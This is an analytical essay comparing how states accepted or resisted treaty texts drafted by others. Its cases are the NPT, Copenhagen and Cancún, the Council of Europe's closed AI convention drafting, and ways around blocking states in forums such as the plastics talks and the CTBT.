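The General Assembly asked the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva, for a treaty to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The committee's co-chairs, the United States and the Soviet Union, wrote most of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) themselves. They began bilateral talks in the autumn of 1966, according to Shaker (2016), an Egyptian diplomat who wrote a history of the negotiations. By mid-December the United States had draft articles to show its NATO allies, and it spent much of the next spring consulting them, mainly about inspection. During those months, the committee's eight non-aligned members had no joint text to discuss.

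On 24 August 1967 the two governments each submitted the same draft, apparently because the Soviet Union insisted on equality. The drafts left Article III, on inspection, blank. Canada, Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia and Poland supported the text without reservations, according to the United Nations' *Disarmament and Related Matters*, but other allies of the two powers, such as Italy and Romania, proposed changes, as did most of the non-aligned members. The outcomes of the main requests were as follows.

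| What non-nuclear states asked for | What the two powers accepted |
|---|---|
| Mexico: move the promises on peaceful uses and disarmament talks from the preamble into the articles | Accepted in January 1968 |
| Romania: oblige nuclear powers to stop making weapons, then reduce and destroy them | A duty to negotiate in good faith (Article VI) |
| Brazil and India: let every state develop nuclear explosives for peaceful purposes | Refused, but Article V promised other states the benefits of such explosions |
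| Sweden: gradually extend inspection to the nuclear powers' civilian facilities | Not in the treaty |
| Romania, the United Arab Republic (Egypt), Nigeria and India: security guarantees | A separate Security Council resolution |
| Italy: a fixed term, renewable for each party | A conference after 25 years to decide on extension |

The revised drafts of 18 January 1968 had eleven articles instead of eight. The British delegate told the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament (1968) that the changes came very largely from proposals made in the committee. The inspection article was also finally ready. Soviet approval had reached the American delegation only hours before the session opened.

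In March the co-chairs accepted a few more requests, including further conferences to review the treaty and a slightly more urgent duty to negotiate on disarmament. Shaker calls these improvements "very meagre" compared with the number of proposals. The co-chairs refused outright to change Articles I, II and III, which covered the transfer and acquisition of weapons, and inspections. Those articles contained compromises the two powers had worked out with each other and with NATO, so any amendment would have meant reopening talks with Moscow and the allied capitals. Other states therefore had the least influence on the points that the two powers had found hardest to settle.

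The committee never endorsed the treaty. The Soviet co-chair, Alexei Roshchin, had told his American counterpart in 1967 that the committee could not do so without unanimity, according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Mission in Geneva to the Department of State*. Roshchin suggested that the co-chairs instead report the draft and the state of the debate to the General Assembly, where they needed only a majority. They did so in March 1968, in a report worded to avoid presenting the draft as the committee's own.

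The United States and the Soviet Union had also delayed a rival forum. The Assembly had decided in 1966 to hold a conference of states without nuclear weapons, and the conference's preparatory committee recommended that it open in March 1968. The two states campaigned successfully to postpone the conference until after the treaty was open for signature, because they feared that the treaty's opponents would use the conference to organise.

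The UN General Assembly's First Committee debated the draft from 26 April to 10 June 1968. Finland's representative said at the *First Committee, 1576th Meeting* that more than seventy delegations had spoken by late May. The sponsors of the resolution, among them the two powers, changed its wording so that the Assembly would "commend" the treaty rather than "endorse" it. On 31 May the drafters revised the treaty itself one last time, mainly to strengthen the articles on peaceful uses of nuclear energy for developing countries.

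Sudan's speech in that debate shows why a government might support a text it thought defective. The Sudanese delegate would have preferred a text that limited the production of nuclear weapons and declared that nobody would use them against non-nuclear states. But he counted seven more countries that could build such weapons fairly soon, and expected each new arsenal to provoke others. "If we delay its adoption, we may have nothing at all," he said, and Sudan co-sponsored the resolution.

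The UN General Assembly's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1968) passed on 12 June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. Albania, Cuba, Tanzania and Zambia voted against it, and Brazil, France and India were among those that abstained. By 1980 the treaty had 112 parties, but none of the four opponents had joined.

A French aide-memoire, summarised by the Wilson Center, described the concessions to Italy, Mexico and others as "more apparent than real". France saw them as a pretext that let delegations give in to intense Soviet and American pressure. France was not neutral, since it had its own nuclear weapons and had boycotted the Geneva talks, but it was right that the core of the treaty did not change. It was too dismissive of Article VI, in which non-nuclear states turned a statement of intent into a legal duty. They have invoked that duty against the nuclear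 powers ever since, although it has no deadline and the powers have kept their weapons.

### Copenhagen and Cancún: similar terms, different receptions

The Copenhagen conference was supposed to complete two years of climate negotiations. But by June 2009 the main draft had grown to nearly 200 pages with thousands of brackets, and ministers could hardly negotiate from it. The Danish government, which held the presidency, reportedly showed its own text to selected countries in November. In the first week of the conference, The Guardian published a leaked document that some negotiators identified as an earlier version of that text.

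On 16 December the Danes announced that they would present two compromise texts. Many delegations, especially from developing countries, objected that further work could be based only on the texts the parties had written themselves. The argument took up most of the day. At ten that evening a vice-president of the conference explained that its president was "consulting on how to conduct consultations". The Danes gave way, and the nine drafting groups started work on the existing texts the next afternoon. About 115 heads of state and government had come to Copenhagen to conclude a deal, but by three o'clock on Friday morning most of the groups had made little progress.

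On the Friday, a group of leaders and representatives of the regional blocs wrote a new text, the Copenhagen Accord, without using either draft from the formal talks. Venezuela said that 25 countries took part, and the United States said about 30. Khor (2009), in *Copenhagen ends by only "noting" an Accord after much wrangling*, gives 26 and calls the meeting secretive. President Obama announced the agreement to the press before the plenary met, and many delegates learned of it from the internet.

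The plenary opened at three on Saturday morning. The Danish prime minister, Lars Løkke Rasmussen, gave delegates an hour to read the accord and decide. Bolivia protested at having so little time to decide on "the lives of millions of people". Tuvalu, Venezuela, Cuba, Nicaragua and Sudan also objected, some to the procedure and some to the weak limits on emissions.

Poor states as well as rich ones supported the accord. Grenada, speaking for the small island states, called the process "sincere and legitimate" and pointed out that its prime minister had taken part. The spokesmen for the African Group and the least developed countries also supported the accord. The American delegate later put the number of objectors at "five or six". But the parties had never agreed on a voting rule for the climate convention, and Papua New Guinea's proposal to allow decisions by a two-thirds majority had failed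 again that month, so Rasmussen could not call a vote.

After hours of informal talks, the plenary agreed to "take note" of the accord, and governments that supported it could add their names. *A Grudging Accord in Climate Talks* (Revkin and Broder, 2009) reports that Robert Orr, a UN official, called the phrase shorthand for acceptance. This overstated how far governments had accepted the text. China, which Grenada had named among the participants, told the same plenary that it was unsure what associating with a text by a "very small group" would mean in law.

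Mexico held the presidency the following year, at Cancún. Its foreign minister, Patricia Espinosa, repeatedly assured delegations that there was no secret Mexican text. She asked pairs of ministers, one from a developed and one from a developing country, to consult the others on each disputed subject. She also reported regularly to the whole conference. On the last afternoon her team released a compromise to all delegations at once, and many applauded it.

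Bolivia objected in the closing plenary that the pledges to cut emissions were far too weak and said there was no consensus. Espinosa answered that consensus did not mean unanimity and did not give one delegation a veto. In the early hours of 11 December 2010, she declared the decision adopted. Bolivia had the stronger argument under the usual definition of consensus, which is the absence of a formal objection, but no other delegation joined it in trying to stop the decision.

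In the Cancún Agreements of 2010, the parties adopted many of the terms of the Copenhagen Accord, which they had only noted in 2009. These terms included the aim of keeping warming below 2°C, a new climate fund and the developed countries' promise to mobilise 100 billion dollars a year by 2020.

### What separates acceptance from revolt?

Five conditions might explain why states accept a text that others wrote, but none was present for every text that passed and absent for the one that failed.

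| | Law of the sea, 1975–82 | NPT, 1967–68 | Copenhagen, 2009 | Cancún, 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate for the drafters | Delegations asked the chairs to write | The Assembly asked the committee, not the two powers | None for the leaders' text | Consultations that the delegations accepted |
| Representative group | Mostly | No | Largely | Largely |
| Access to drafts | Yes | From August 1967 | Very late | To all at once |
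| Time to amend | Seven years | Over nine months | One hour | A few hours on the final text |
| Gains for states outside the room | Zones, seabed authority | Fewer nuclear rivals, peaceful uses | Finance | Finance |
| Decision | Adopted by vote | Commended by vote | Noted | Adopted over one objection |

Part of the difference comes from the decision rule, not the drafting. About 3 per cent of the parties at Copenhagen openly opposed the accord. About the same share of those taking part voted against the NPT and the law of the sea treaty, and many more abstained. The accord would almost certainly have passed under a two-thirds rule, and a single objector could have blocked either treaty under the rule used at Copenhagen.

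Whether the drafters represent other states seems to matter less than one might expect. In 1967 the two superpowers represented only themselves and their allies, yet most states accepted their treaty. The leaders' group at Copenhagen included members of every major bloc of developing countries, which gave the accord many defenders. But Grenada could not consent for Tuvalu, although both belonged to the alliance of small island states. A bloc's representative helps only if the other members can give instructions and see the draft before the deal is final.

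A mandate helps in a more limited way. Once the law of the sea delegates had asked their chairs for a text, they could no longer object that the chairs had no right to write one, though they could still attack its contents. The NPT drafters had no such mandate, but they compensated by leaving their draft open to amendment for months.

The revolt at Copenhagen most plausibly happened because delegations saw the draft late and had no real chance to change it. Critics could object to both the accord's content and the procedure, and even governments that liked the content found the procedure hard to defend. At Cancún delegates also had only a few hours with the final text, but they had followed the consultations behind it and knew most of the content from the year before. That left Bolivia with only its objection to the substance, on which the others had already decided to compromise. For an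 AI treaty, an hour would be even less adequate for a delegation that first had to find an expert.

States that did not help draft the text must also prefer it to no agreement. For Sudan, the alternative to the NPT was more nuclear-armed states, and for many poor countries, the alternative to the Copenhagen Accord was losing the promised money. But an agreement can benefit enough states to attract most of them and still not help the one with the most to lose. Tuvalu expected the sea to cover its islands with or without the accord, and found the same money insulting.

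Research on negotiation management suggests that procedure matters. Monheim's *The 'power of process'* (2013) examined three failed conferences and the later ones that succeeded: Copenhagen and Cancún on climate, Seattle (1999) and Doha (2001) on trade, and Cartagena (1999) and Montreal (2000) on biosafety. A 2016 article with the same title draws on observation of the climate talks and 55 interviews with negotiators, UN officials and organisers. It concludes that power and interests stayed largely the same between Copenhagen and Cancún, so better management explains much of the difference in outcome.

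Monheim argues that organisers can make it easier to find a deal acceptable to all by getting negotiators to explain the interests behind their positions. *The Organization of Global Negotiations* (2005), by Joanna Depledge, a former official of the UN climate secretariat, also treats the choice of chairs, texts and meeting formats as an influence on the outcome, and describes a tension between efficiency and openness. *Conducting Global Climate Change Negotiations* (Monheim, 2015) adds that success at the top depends on dozens of lower-level groups and their chairs. At Copenhagen, the nine drafting groups had less than a day before the leaders took over.

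The comparison of Copenhagen with Cancún is the best available, because the parties and most of the terms were the same. But management was not the only thing that had changed. Expectations were much lower in 2010, few heads of government attended, and well over a hundred states had already associated themselves with the accord. Delegates also knew that a second collapse might end the UN climate talks. In all three of Monheim's pairs, the failure came before the success, so the later organisers could learn from the earlier ones and the delegates had more reason to compromise. Isolating the effect of management would also require conferences that changed their procedure and failed again, and conferences that succeeded under poor management.

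The four cases in the table also cannot show how much each condition contributes, because five conditions, each either present or absent, can combine in 32 ways. The cases are more useful for refuting strong claims. The NPT shows that other states can accept a draft by two great powers, and Copenhagen shows that including members of every bloc in the drafting group does not guarantee acceptance.

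Monheim's argument also applies to a particular kind of negotiation, which Global Policy's *Book Review* describes as one where states decide by consensus and their interests overlap only narrowly. In such a negotiation, good management can keep a dispute over procedure from wrecking a deal that most governments would accept. It probably cannot win over a government that rejects the substance. The law of the sea conference did not win over the United States in 1982, even after eight years of openness and with a text that nearly every other state had helped to shape.

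## What happened when an AI treaty was drafted behind closed doors?

At Copenhagen, states left out of the drafting revolted. The Council of Europe avoided that problem when it negotiated its AI treaty between 2022 and 2024, because every state that might join could sit in the drafting group. But the committee in charge shut out campaign groups, companies and academics. They couldn't block the treaty, but they could ask whether governments were using the closed meetings to weaken it.

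The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law requires its parties to apply their existing duties in those three fields to AI systems. People whose rights an AI system significantly affects must be able to get information about it and challenge its decisions. The convention creates no new human rights and sets no limit on training compute.

Much of what is known about the bargaining comes from *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), a study for the Global Public Policy Institute. It relies heavily on seven interviews, including two with members of the committee's bureau (its steering group) and one each with a government participant, a European Commission representative, a campaigner and a private-sector representative. The official meeting reports list the subjects of debate but rarely record which government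 took which side, so they are little help in checking the interviewees' accounts.

### Who could vote and who could watch?

The Council of Europe's Committee on Artificial Intelligence began work in 2022 under Thomas Schneider, a Swiss ambassador. Each member state had a vote. At its first meeting, in April, the committee told Schneider to write a draft and promised "an inclusive and transparent approach to the negotiations", according to a Council of Europe list of decisions. His text, known as the zero draft, became the basis for the talks.

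Other states could attend as observers, as could private organisations that the member states admitted. The committee admitted 13 such organisations at four meetings between September 2022 and October 2023, including trade unions, consumer groups and broadcasters. Hoxtell counts 68 representatives of civil society, academia and industry who took part in all, but from January 2023 they could not join the drafting group that worked on the text.

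| Participants | Vote | Plenary | Drafting group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46 member states | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Non-member states, such as the United States, Canada and Japan | No | Yes | Yes |
| European Union, represented by the Commission | No, but 27 members had votes | Yes | Yes |
| Other international organisations, such as UNESCO | No | Yes | No |
| Civil society, companies and academics | No | Yes | No |

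The United States thus had no vote but helped to write the text. By the end, 11 non-member states had joined the talks, according to the Council of Europe's *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)*, so 57 states and the EU were entitled to take part in the drafting. That is far more than a chair usually invites to a small group. However, the participants' list in the Council of Europe's *2nd Plenary Meeting, List of Decisions* (2022) shows no representative for Croatia, Cyprus, Iceland or Monaco.

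### How the committee closed the drafting group

At that second plenary, in September 2022, the United States proposed a drafting group limited to potential parties, and Canada and the United Kingdom spoke in support. The official records do not name these three states. The information comes from *Third Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* (2022), a report by the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), a business organisation, on the January 2023 meeting, which it misdates by a year.

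According to the ICC, the committee never formally approved the proposal, but the minutes presented it as approved. Statewatch's *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence* quotes a similar account from the news site Euractiv. Euractiv's anonymous sources said that the United States had pressured the secretariat, which wanted an American signature on the treaty.

However, the Council of Europe's list of decisions is dated the last day of the September meeting and already includes the drafting group. Adopting the list was the final agenda item. If the date is right, the secretariat did not add the decision months later. Delegates may have heard the proposal, raised no formal objection and then adopted it as part of the list. That would be consensus in the usual sense, but it would also explain why some people in the room thought they had decided nothing.

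The question came up again in January 2023, after six organisations, including AlgorithmWatch, Fair Trials and the Istanbul Bar Association, had written to Schneider to ask for places in the group or, failing that, permission to watch. Four member states supported closer observation, according to the Council of Europe's *3rd Plenary Meeting, Meeting Report* (2023). The ICC names Slovenia and Austria among the sympathetic delegations. Schneider answered that the committee had already decided, and he invited the voting members to consider whether to revise the decision.

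The United Kingdom and the EU then suggested keeping the decision, and the other delegations agreed. EU governments held 27 of the 46 votes, so their position probably decided the outcome. Hoxtell's interviewees said the Commission at first favoured an open process but gave way because some EU governments sided with the British and the Americans.

### What observers could still see and say

In return, Schneider offered the observers a plenary before and after each session of the drafting group. They could propose wording at the first plenary, receive the new draft within a few days with reasons for the changes, and comment on it until the end of the next plenary.

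The Council of Europe's *4th Plenary Meeting, Meeting Report* (2023) records that the secretariat raised the classification of documents from "restricted" to "confidential" in February 2023, after what Schneider called breaches of confidentiality. A private-sector interviewee told Hoxtell that the secrecy made it harder for observers to gather comments from their members. But at the same meeting the committee decided to publish its revised zero draft, and a consolidated draft followed in July.

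Later, the excluded delegations had too little time to review the drafts. The committee scheduled the December 2023 drafting session before the plenary so that these delegations could discuss the group's newest text at the plenary (Council of Europe, *7th Plenary Meeting, Meeting Report*, 2023), but they received all eight revised chapters only the day before (Council of Europe, *8th Plenary Meeting, Meeting Report*, 2023).

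The next drafting suggestions went out on Friday 19 January 2024 for a plenary that opened the following Tuesday. By then Schneider was asking delegations to concentrate on the text before them and not make new proposals (Council of Europe's *9th Plenary Meeting, Meeting Report* (2024)). The drafting group had also held five informal meetings between plenaries. Hoxtell's civil society interviewee said that campaigners often had to repeat their written comments aloud to be sure the committee acknowledged them.

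### Were the reasons for secrecy good ones?

Speed is the least convincing reason that officials gave. ICC's *Second Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* (2022) gives the original deadline as November 2023, and the committee finished in March 2024. But the longest early delay came from the EU, which was still negotiating its own AI Act, a law that places duties on both companies and public bodies. At the September 2022 plenary, the EU's delegation could ask questions but not take positions because it had no negotiating mandate, according to the Council of Europe's *2nd Plenary Meeting, Meeting Report* (2023).

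The mandate came that November, and Hoxtell dates the start of serious negotiations to the following spring. The committee then needed only about a year, which Global Partners Digital's *The world's first treaty on AI* (2024) calls "breakneck speed". Eight civil society organisations had urged the EU to stop holding up the talks, as CADE's *Civil society organisations urge EU not to delay development* reports, but a drafting session with dozens of extra speakers would probably still have taken longer.

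Candour is a better argument for closed doors than speed. Schneider told the February plenary that delegates must be able to take positions without being quoted in public. A government that is still debating a law at home can hardly try out a concession abroad if its parliament will read about it the next morning. But six of the observer organisations had offered to sit in silence, which would have resolved the worry about speed. It would also have resolved the worry about candour if governments had trusted them to keep the discussions confidential.

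Officials didn't trust everyone in the plenary, because positions had been leaking. But excluding people also gave them a reason to leak. Statewatch published the zero draft and a compilation of comments on it from governments and others, saying this would restore some transparency to a process that had shut civil society out. The stricter classification didn't prevent leaks either. In March 2024, the journalist Luca Bertuzzi published an unofficial version of the finished draft before the official release, according to CADE's *Council of Europe* (2024).

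Critics also objected on principle. Statewatch found it ironic that a closed group of governments was writing a treaty on democracy and the rule of law that had much in it about transparency. Hoxtell adds that excluding civil society went against the committee's own terms of reference, which called for its meaningful participation.

### Does the treaty cover private companies?

Negotiators considered an opt-out rule, under which the treaty would cover private companies unless a government exempted them, and an opt-in rule, under which it would cover them only if a government chose to include them. A government could exclude its companies under either rule, but under the opt-out rule it would have to announce that it was exempting them from a human rights treaty.

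The EU wanted the opt-out. Its AI Act would bind European companies anyway, and the Commission argued that the risks to human rights were the same whether a company or a ministry used an AI system. The United States would accept binding rules only for public bodies and for companies acting on their behalf. Congress had not passed a general law on AI, and the Biden administration did not want to commit to rules it had no power to impose at home. Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom supported the American position.

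This dispute began before the drafting group first met. At the plenary of September 2022, with observers present, some delegations argued that the treaty should concentrate on public authorities. Several other delegations asked in their comments on the zero draft for the treaty to cover the private sector, but the British comments, written earlier that month, did not. The zero draft itself probably applied beyond the public sector, although Statewatch thought it did not. The Council of Europe's summary lists "additional requirements" for public bodies, which suggests that the other rules applied more widely.

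According to the Council of Europe's *5th Plenary Meeting, Meeting Report* (2023), the subject returned to the plenary in April 2023. It came up again that October and December and was still open in January 2024, so observers had several chances to argue about it in front of the governments concerned. AlgorithmWatch warned that leaving companies out "would send a dangerous signal".

The final text is closer to the American position. Each party must apply the convention to public authorities and to private actors working for them. It can choose whether and how to apply the convention's obligations to other companies, but must state its choice when it ratifies, a condition the Commission obtained. Governments can still choose weak measures for these companies.

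### Does it cover national security?

The positions were reversed on national security, which the United States wanted the treaty to cover and the EU insisted on exempting. American officials reasoned that a government that disregards human rights, such as China's, could not then join the treaty without accepting limits on how its security services used AI. They also thought that democracies should not set a precedent by exempting themselves.

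The Commission could not agree, because EU governments control national security themselves. They had already widened the AI Act's exemption for military purposes to cover all defence and national security purposes, and they gave the Commission no mandate to negotiate on the subject in Strasbourg. The zero draft had left out national defence because the Council of Europe's statute excludes it.

The United States eventually gave in. Article 3 exempts activities that protect national security, on the understanding that they "are conducted in a manner consistent with applicable international law", including human rights law. Campaigners had feared that the exemption would cover abuses, and Hoxtell's civil society interviewee counted this wording as a success for them. The success is modest, because governments already had to comply with international law.

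### What can the closed room explain?

On both clauses, the side that could not compromise got most of what it needed. American negotiators had no authority from Congress to bind companies, and the Commission had no authority from EU governments to discuss national security. A few campaigners in the drafting group could not have changed either limit. They were already making their case in the plenary, and the governments that disagreed with them had heard it.

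The companies' experience supports this. The committee excluded Meta, Microsoft and IBM from the drafting group, just as it excluded AlgorithmWatch, yet the treaty placed no new direct duties on industry. Hoxtell notes that industry's attendance at plenaries dropped considerably after the draft of July 2023 came out. Companies did not need a place in the group as long as several governments already held similar views. They may also have had easier access to officials in national capitals, in which case closing the drafting group hurt them less than it hurt the campaigners.

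Secrecy could still have affected the result in less visible ways. Ministers may instruct a delegation differently if they expect voters to read its statements, and campaigners in Ottawa or Tokyo would have had more evidence to use if the reports had recorded what Canada and Japan said. But the press had exposed the main dispute by June 2023, when Euractiv reported that the United States was pushing to weaken the treaty, and American policy did not change as a result.

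The bargaining positions are enough to explain the two largest compromises, but closed drafting may have mattered more for smaller choices of words. In January 2024 delegations were still discussing whether governments should "ensure" certain outcomes or only "seek to ensure" them. A government that tries and fails breaks the first duty but not the second. The plenary could comment on such phrases, but the drafting group revised them in private, and the reports do not show who wanted the weaker ones. Nobody can say how an open group would have chosen, because there is no comparable AI treaty.

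### What did the observers achieve?

Article 16 requires assessments of how AI systems affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Hoxtell credits civil society with the article, but observers more likely helped to keep or strengthen this duty than to create it. The zero draft already had a chapter on such assessments, and in November 2022 the committee's bureau proposed putting a general duty to carry them out in the treaty, according to the Council of Europe's *2nd Bureau Meeting, Abridged Report* (2022). The committee moved the detailed assessment method into a separate voluntary document.

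Campaigners also secured language on environmental assessments in the explanatory report, which guides how the treaty is interpreted, and the EU openly backed them. A government participant told Hoxtell that the campaigners' arguments had influenced negotiating positions. Campaigners exerted all of this influence through the plenary or friendly delegations.

They had less success with firm prohibitions. In December 2023 the plenary considered a legal duty to terminate AI systems "if human control was no longer possible", though the report does not say who proposed it. The final treaty contains no such duty and leaves bans and moratoria to national authorities.

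When the committee approved the draft in March 2024, the European Network of National Human Rights Institutions made a statement raising concerns about the draft's contents and how the committee had examined them. The Center for AI and Digital Policy joined the statement, and Equinet, a network of equality bodies, joined part of it. The committee took note, according to the Council of Europe's *10th Plenary Meeting, Meeting Report* (2024).

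### Who was absent, and who has joined?

The governments that negotiated the treaty mostly agreed on its aims. China, India and Russia took no part, and few developing countries did. Argentina, Costa Rica, Peru and Uruguay became observers only in October 2023, when a consolidated draft already existed and five months of talks remained. To some extent the organisers wanted a like-minded group. In September 2022 Jan Kleijssen, a Council of Europe director, warned that undemocratic states might otherwise take the lead in writing global standards.

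Hoxtell concludes that if like-minded states had to compromise this much, efforts at the United Nations are unlikely to produce meaningful AI regulation in the near term. That is plausible for a treaty on human rights, where China and the EU disagree about its purpose. It is less certain for a narrower treaty against a danger that rivals both fear, since the United States and the Soviet Union wrote the NPT together.

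The Parliamentary Assembly, which brings together members of national parliaments, backed the draft by 66 votes to none in April 2024, according to *Towards the Final Adoption of the Framework Convention on AI*. The Committee of Ministers adopted it a month later. Nine states and the EU, which signed for its 27 members, did so on 5 September, the first day they could. By September 2025, Montenegro, Liechtenstein, Canada, Japan, Switzerland, Ukraine and Uruguay had also signed, bringing the total to 16 states and the EU.

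The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. It was not yet in force in November 2025, though the European Commission had proposed in June 2025 that the EU ratify it. The Council of Europe's treaty office keeps the current official list of signatures and ratifications.

The United States signed on the first day, but Hoxtell thinks it is highly unlikely to ratify under President Trump. The EU had accepted weaker rules on companies largely to attract countries outside the Union, and it may have gained only a signature from the United States. The concession could still succeed with Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, which had asked for the same flexibility and have also signed.

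## What can the other states do when one state blocks?

China, India and Russia did not take part in the Council of Europe's talks, so none of them could block the AI treaty. In a worldwide negotiation, at least one government will probably object at the end. The others can then vote in the same forum, take the text to the UN General Assembly, start a separate process among willing states, let the objector opt out of the disputed part, or agree on general duties and postpone the rest. Each option can get around an objection to the wording, but none can make the objector ratify, so their value depends on how much the treaty could achieve without that state.

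### Voting in the same forum

The simplest option is to vote, where the rules allow it. In the autumn of 2026, the parties to the UN convention against organised crime voted to open negotiations on an environmental crime protocol by 83 to 12, with 27 abstentions, according to Mail & Guardian's *UN backs negotiations on global protocol to tackle environmental crime* (2026). The United States argued that states should first make better use of the existing convention, but the conference rejected its three amendments. A new committee will hold four sessions of up to ten days each and should submit a draft in 2028 if possible. By contrast, the parties to the weapons convention decide by consensus, and in November 2026 they could not agree to include the word "negotiate" in their mandate on autonomous weapons.

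The right to vote can help even if nobody uses it. Trash Hero's *Obstructionist Tactics in Decision Making* (2024) points out that the negotiations on high seas biodiversity and on mercury both had voting rules, and that delegations generally compromised instead of voting. When states adopted the high seas treaty, one country stated its reservations but did not ask for a vote. Trash Hero campaigns against plastic waste and wanted a voting rule for the plastics talks, so it had reason to pick favourable examples. The effect is still plausible, because a government that expects to lose a vote has more to gain from bargaining than from waiting.

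Voting can also help a text's opponents. In April 2025, members of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, approved draft rules that would charge ships for emissions above set limits. The United States then threatened sanctions and visa restrictions against countries that backed a global fee, and in October members passed a Saudi motion to postpone adoption for a year, according to HeadTopics' *IMO delays global shipping emissions fee decision until next year* (2026). World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) reports that members postponed adoption again on 4 December 2026, although most countries supported the rules' core design.

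Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) reports that the closing plenary approved a weaker text. Any such alternative would still need approval in April 2027 and adoption in October, according to Arab News' *UN maritime agency delays adopting plan to decarbonize ships*. No single IMO member has a veto, but a powerful one can put enough pressure on the others to change the majority.

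### Plastics: the cost of an unsettled voting rule

Negotiators of a plastics treaty have worked since 2022 without agreeing whether they may vote. Under their draft rules, they were to seek consensus and, "as a last resort", decide by two thirds of those present and voting. At the second session, in Paris in 2023, Saudi Arabia refused to discuss the treaty until the others put this rule in brackets. Iran, India, Brazil and China supported the challenge, and the argument took up two of the five days, according to Dialogue Earth's *Could voting break the plastics treaty deadlock?*. Eswatini, Rwanda, New Zealand, the Cook Islands and several other countries spoke in favour of voting if consensus failed, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2023).

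The compromise kept the two-thirds rule but made it hard to use. The UN Environment Programme's *Draft rules of procedure for the work of the intergovernmental negotiating committee* (2024) prints the rule without brackets and states that the draft rules apply provisionally. But it also includes the statement agreed in Paris, under which members "will recall this lack of agreement" if anyone invokes the rule. Calling a vote would therefore have started a second dispute, over whether the vote was valid, and no chair has done so.

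About 100 countries want the plastics treaty to address the growth of plastic production, while the United States, Saudi Arabia and other oil producers oppose any limit. Talks in Busan in late 2024 and in Geneva in August 2025 both ended without a treaty. Dialogue Earth attributes much of this to the lack of a vote, but a vote might not have produced production limits either. If all 184 participating countries had voted, a two-thirds majority would have required 123. With 100 votes in favour, the limits would have passed only if no more than 50 countries had voted against them. Even if the limits had passed, the main producers could have stayed out of the treaty.

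Even so, the uncertainty left opponents of production limits with little reason to offer a compromise, because they could expect to stop any text. It also prevented supporters from finding out how many undecided countries would have sided with them.

The chair of the Geneva talks resigned, and the committee met for one day in February 2026, solely to elect officers, according to EIN Presswire's *Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee on Plastic Pollution*. The new chair, Julio Cordano, has since written an "aid to negotiations" with optional wording that would exclude plastic production, or at least production levels, from the treaty, KSL's *Plastics treaty chair seeks common ground as countries divided over plastic-production limits* reported in December. Negotiations resume in Nairobi in March 2027. Cordano thinks a deal is possible there, according to CNA's *Plastic treaty talks chair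 sees deal possible in March* (2026), though the talks were planned for two years and have taken more than four.

### Taking the text to the General Assembly

States that cannot vote where they negotiate may be able to do so in the General Assembly, where every UN member has a seat.

The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty under a consensus rule. India objected to the clause on entry into force and to the lack of a timetable for nuclear disarmament. Its opposition ended the Geneva talks on 22 August 1996, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive. On the same day, Australia wrote to the president of the UN General Assembly to ask for a meeting on the treaty (UN General Assembly, 1996). Australia could do this quickly because the Assembly had declared in December 1995 that it was ready to resume the subject before its next annual session.

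A group of 126 states, including Australia, sponsored a resolution to adopt the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. United Nations' *General Assembly Would Adopt Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (1996) notes that the sponsors described the text as identical to the one from Geneva. They had good reason to leave it unchanged, since any revision would have invited other delegations to reopen their own compromises. On 10 September 1996 the Assembly adopted the treaty by 158 votes to 3, with 5 abstentions and 19 members not voting, according to UN General Assembly's *Comprehensive nuclear-test-ban treaty* (1996). India, Bhutan and Libya voted against. Bhutan had agreed in a 1949 treaty to be guided by India in its foreign relations.

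Supporters of the Arms Trade Treaty used the same route in 2013. The treaty requires governments to assess whether weapons they export could be used to commit serious abuses. A first conference failed in July 2012, when the United States asked for more time. The final conference, held from 18 to 28 March 2013, failed because Iran, North Korea and Syria objected, according to Northeastern University School of Law's *UN Votes to Adopt Arms Trade Treaty* (2013). On 2 April, the General Assembly adopted the text by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2013), noted that Angola and Cape Verde afterwards told the secretariat they had meant to vote in favour, which would have brought the total to 156.

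The delay may even have improved the treaty. A commentator on the Arms Trade Treaty blog's *We have an Arms Trade Treaty! But the hard work starts now* (2013) wrote that supporters should thank the United States for the failure of July 2012, because the adopted text was much stronger than the July draft. This is one observer's opinion, but a block does sometimes stop a text that was not worth adopting.

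Going to the Assembly takes little time, but it requires a finished text and a large majority willing to defend it unchanged. It may also make governments more cautious in the original forum, since they know that an objection there may not be final. The Conference on Disarmament has not produced another treaty since 1996, although its members' disputes over what to negotiate next are at least as good an explanation.

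### How the test ban treaty gave back the veto

The Arms Trade Treaty needed ratification by any 50 states, as Amnesty International's *UN puts human rights at heart of historic Arms Trade Treaty* (2013) explained, so the three objectors could not prevent it from entering into force in December 2014. Article XIV of the test ban treaty instead requires ratification by all 44 states listed in an annex. The annex lists the states that took part in the 1996 Geneva talks and had nuclear power or research reactors, including India, Pakistan and North Korea. India could not stop the Assembly from adopting the treaty, but it could stop the treaty from entering into force by not ratifying it.

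The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it, so any one of them can block it. India, Pakistan and North Korea have never signed. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States signed but did not ratify, and the US Senate voted against ratification in 1999. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in November 2023, bringing the number of missing ratifications to nine. More than 170 other states have ratified, but the treaty is still not in force thirty years after its adoption.

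Requiring a long list of states to ratify makes failure likely even if each of them is well disposed. If 44 states must ratify and each has a 95 per cent chance of doing so, independently of the others, the chance that all of them will is 0.95 to the power 44, or about 10 per cent. If each has a 99 per cent chance, the chance that all will ratify is still only 64 per cent.

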